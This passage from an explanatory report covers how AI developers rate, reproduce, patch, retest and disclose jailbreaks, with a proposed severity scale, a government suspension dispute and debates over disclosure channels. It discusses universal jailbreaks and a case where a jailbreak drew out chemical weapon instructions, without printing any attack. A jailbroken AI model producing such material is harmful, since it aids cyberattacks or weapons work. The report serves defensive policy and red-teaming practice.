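| Capability gain | Low: experts save a little time | Highest: speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Low: one type of flaw, one product | High: exploits, malware and network intrusion |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low: needs a skilled user and dozens of retries | High: works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Zero: took months to find, and the finder reported it privately | Full: someone has posted it on a public forum |

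The narrow jailbreak would rate near the bottom of the scale and the universal one at or near the top. Assessors could raise the narrow jailbreak's level if it uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can never set a level below the one the scores give. If the finder of the narrow jailbreak published it, its discoverability score would immediately jump, so developers need to rescore old findings when circumstances change.

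Capability gain matters most because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have scored highly, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

Under this rule, if a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a universal jailbreak of the well-guarded model may score zero, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. That is a sensible measure of the extra harm from one jailbreak, but developers could use each other's weak safeguards to excuse their own.

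The rule also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Based on the company's own findings, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0, the level that needs no urgent response. A government concerned about what a technique might do on harder targets would want assessors to test those targets before rating it CJS-0.

Anthropic published the draft at the start of July, and IT Brief covered it on 4 July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the idea with the scores security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. By early December there was no sign that Anthropic had revised the draft or that another developer or a standards body had formally adopted it.

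### Triage and reproduction

A developer's first task is to get the full report. On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. A developer can't reproduce a jailbreak from a verbal description alone, so the report should include the exact prompts and answers, the time, the model and settings, and how many attempts failed.

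The developer can then provisionally rate the jailbreak's severity, probably within hours. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Next, staff rerun the attack on the deployed service. A few failed attempts don't rule out a working jailbreak, because it may succeed only a fifth of the time. Staff also need to check which model answered, since an alarming answer may have come from Opus 4.8. They run the same requests on weaker models to get a first estimate of capability gain, then try harder targets to see whether that estimate holds.

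Meanwhile, the developer must decide whether to keep the model available. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Instead of shutting the model down completely, the developer could temporarily widen the safety margin around the affected subject or limit access for new accounts. Either step would inconvenience some customers for a few days, but far less than a suspension would, and would show that the company took the report seriously.

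Stored conversations can reveal whether anyone has already used the technique. Anthropic had 30 days of records, so throughout the June episode it could search back to Fable 5's release. If a jailbreak surfaced two months after its first use, records of the early cases might no longer exist.

### Patching and retesting

Anthropic had a patch ready within 18 days of the order, but it was also negotiating with the government during that time, so this is a poor guide to how long a patch takes.

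A patched system needs at least three tests. The first repeats the original attack. To claim a block rate above 99% with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all of which must fail. The second uses variants written by people who did not build the patch, to see whether the patch blocks the method or only the reported wording. The third runs harmless requests that resemble the attack, in this case ordinary debugging and repairs, and compares how many the old and new versions block. Anthropic published a result for the first test but only a general admission for the third.

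An outside tester should repeat the work where possible. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give government testers earlier pre-release access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

### Disclosure

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report one. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI,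 which tests models for developers and governments, so both writers have a professional interest in better reporting channels, though their examples are specific.

Anthropic restricts disclosure of weapons jailbreaks much more than cyber jailbreaks. Its bounty for weapons jailbreaks requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. The programme it opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension pays nothing but requires no such agreement. Researchers in that programme can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains the difference, and want Anthropic to allow the same openness about weapons jailbreaks.

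They propose that agreements keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix, or after a fixed period if no fix appears. Researchers should always be free to tell governments and other affected developers. A software patch usually closes a flaw for good, but a patched classifier may still miss close variants of a jailbreak. Because the details can remain useful to attackers after a fix, it makes sense to withhold them and publish only a general description.

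In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant officials at the same time, set a publication deadline, and report how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at a US research institute, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond. The leading developers have already voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes, but the agreement doesn't give outside researchers a place to submit reports.

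Under such a system, Anthropic and the government would have received Amazon's report at the same time, with a severity rating from someone who had no stake in the model. The government might still have disagreed with the rating, but both sides would have read the same report.

### The pause in November

The June order took a model away from customers who were already using it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had chosen to pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also said that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.
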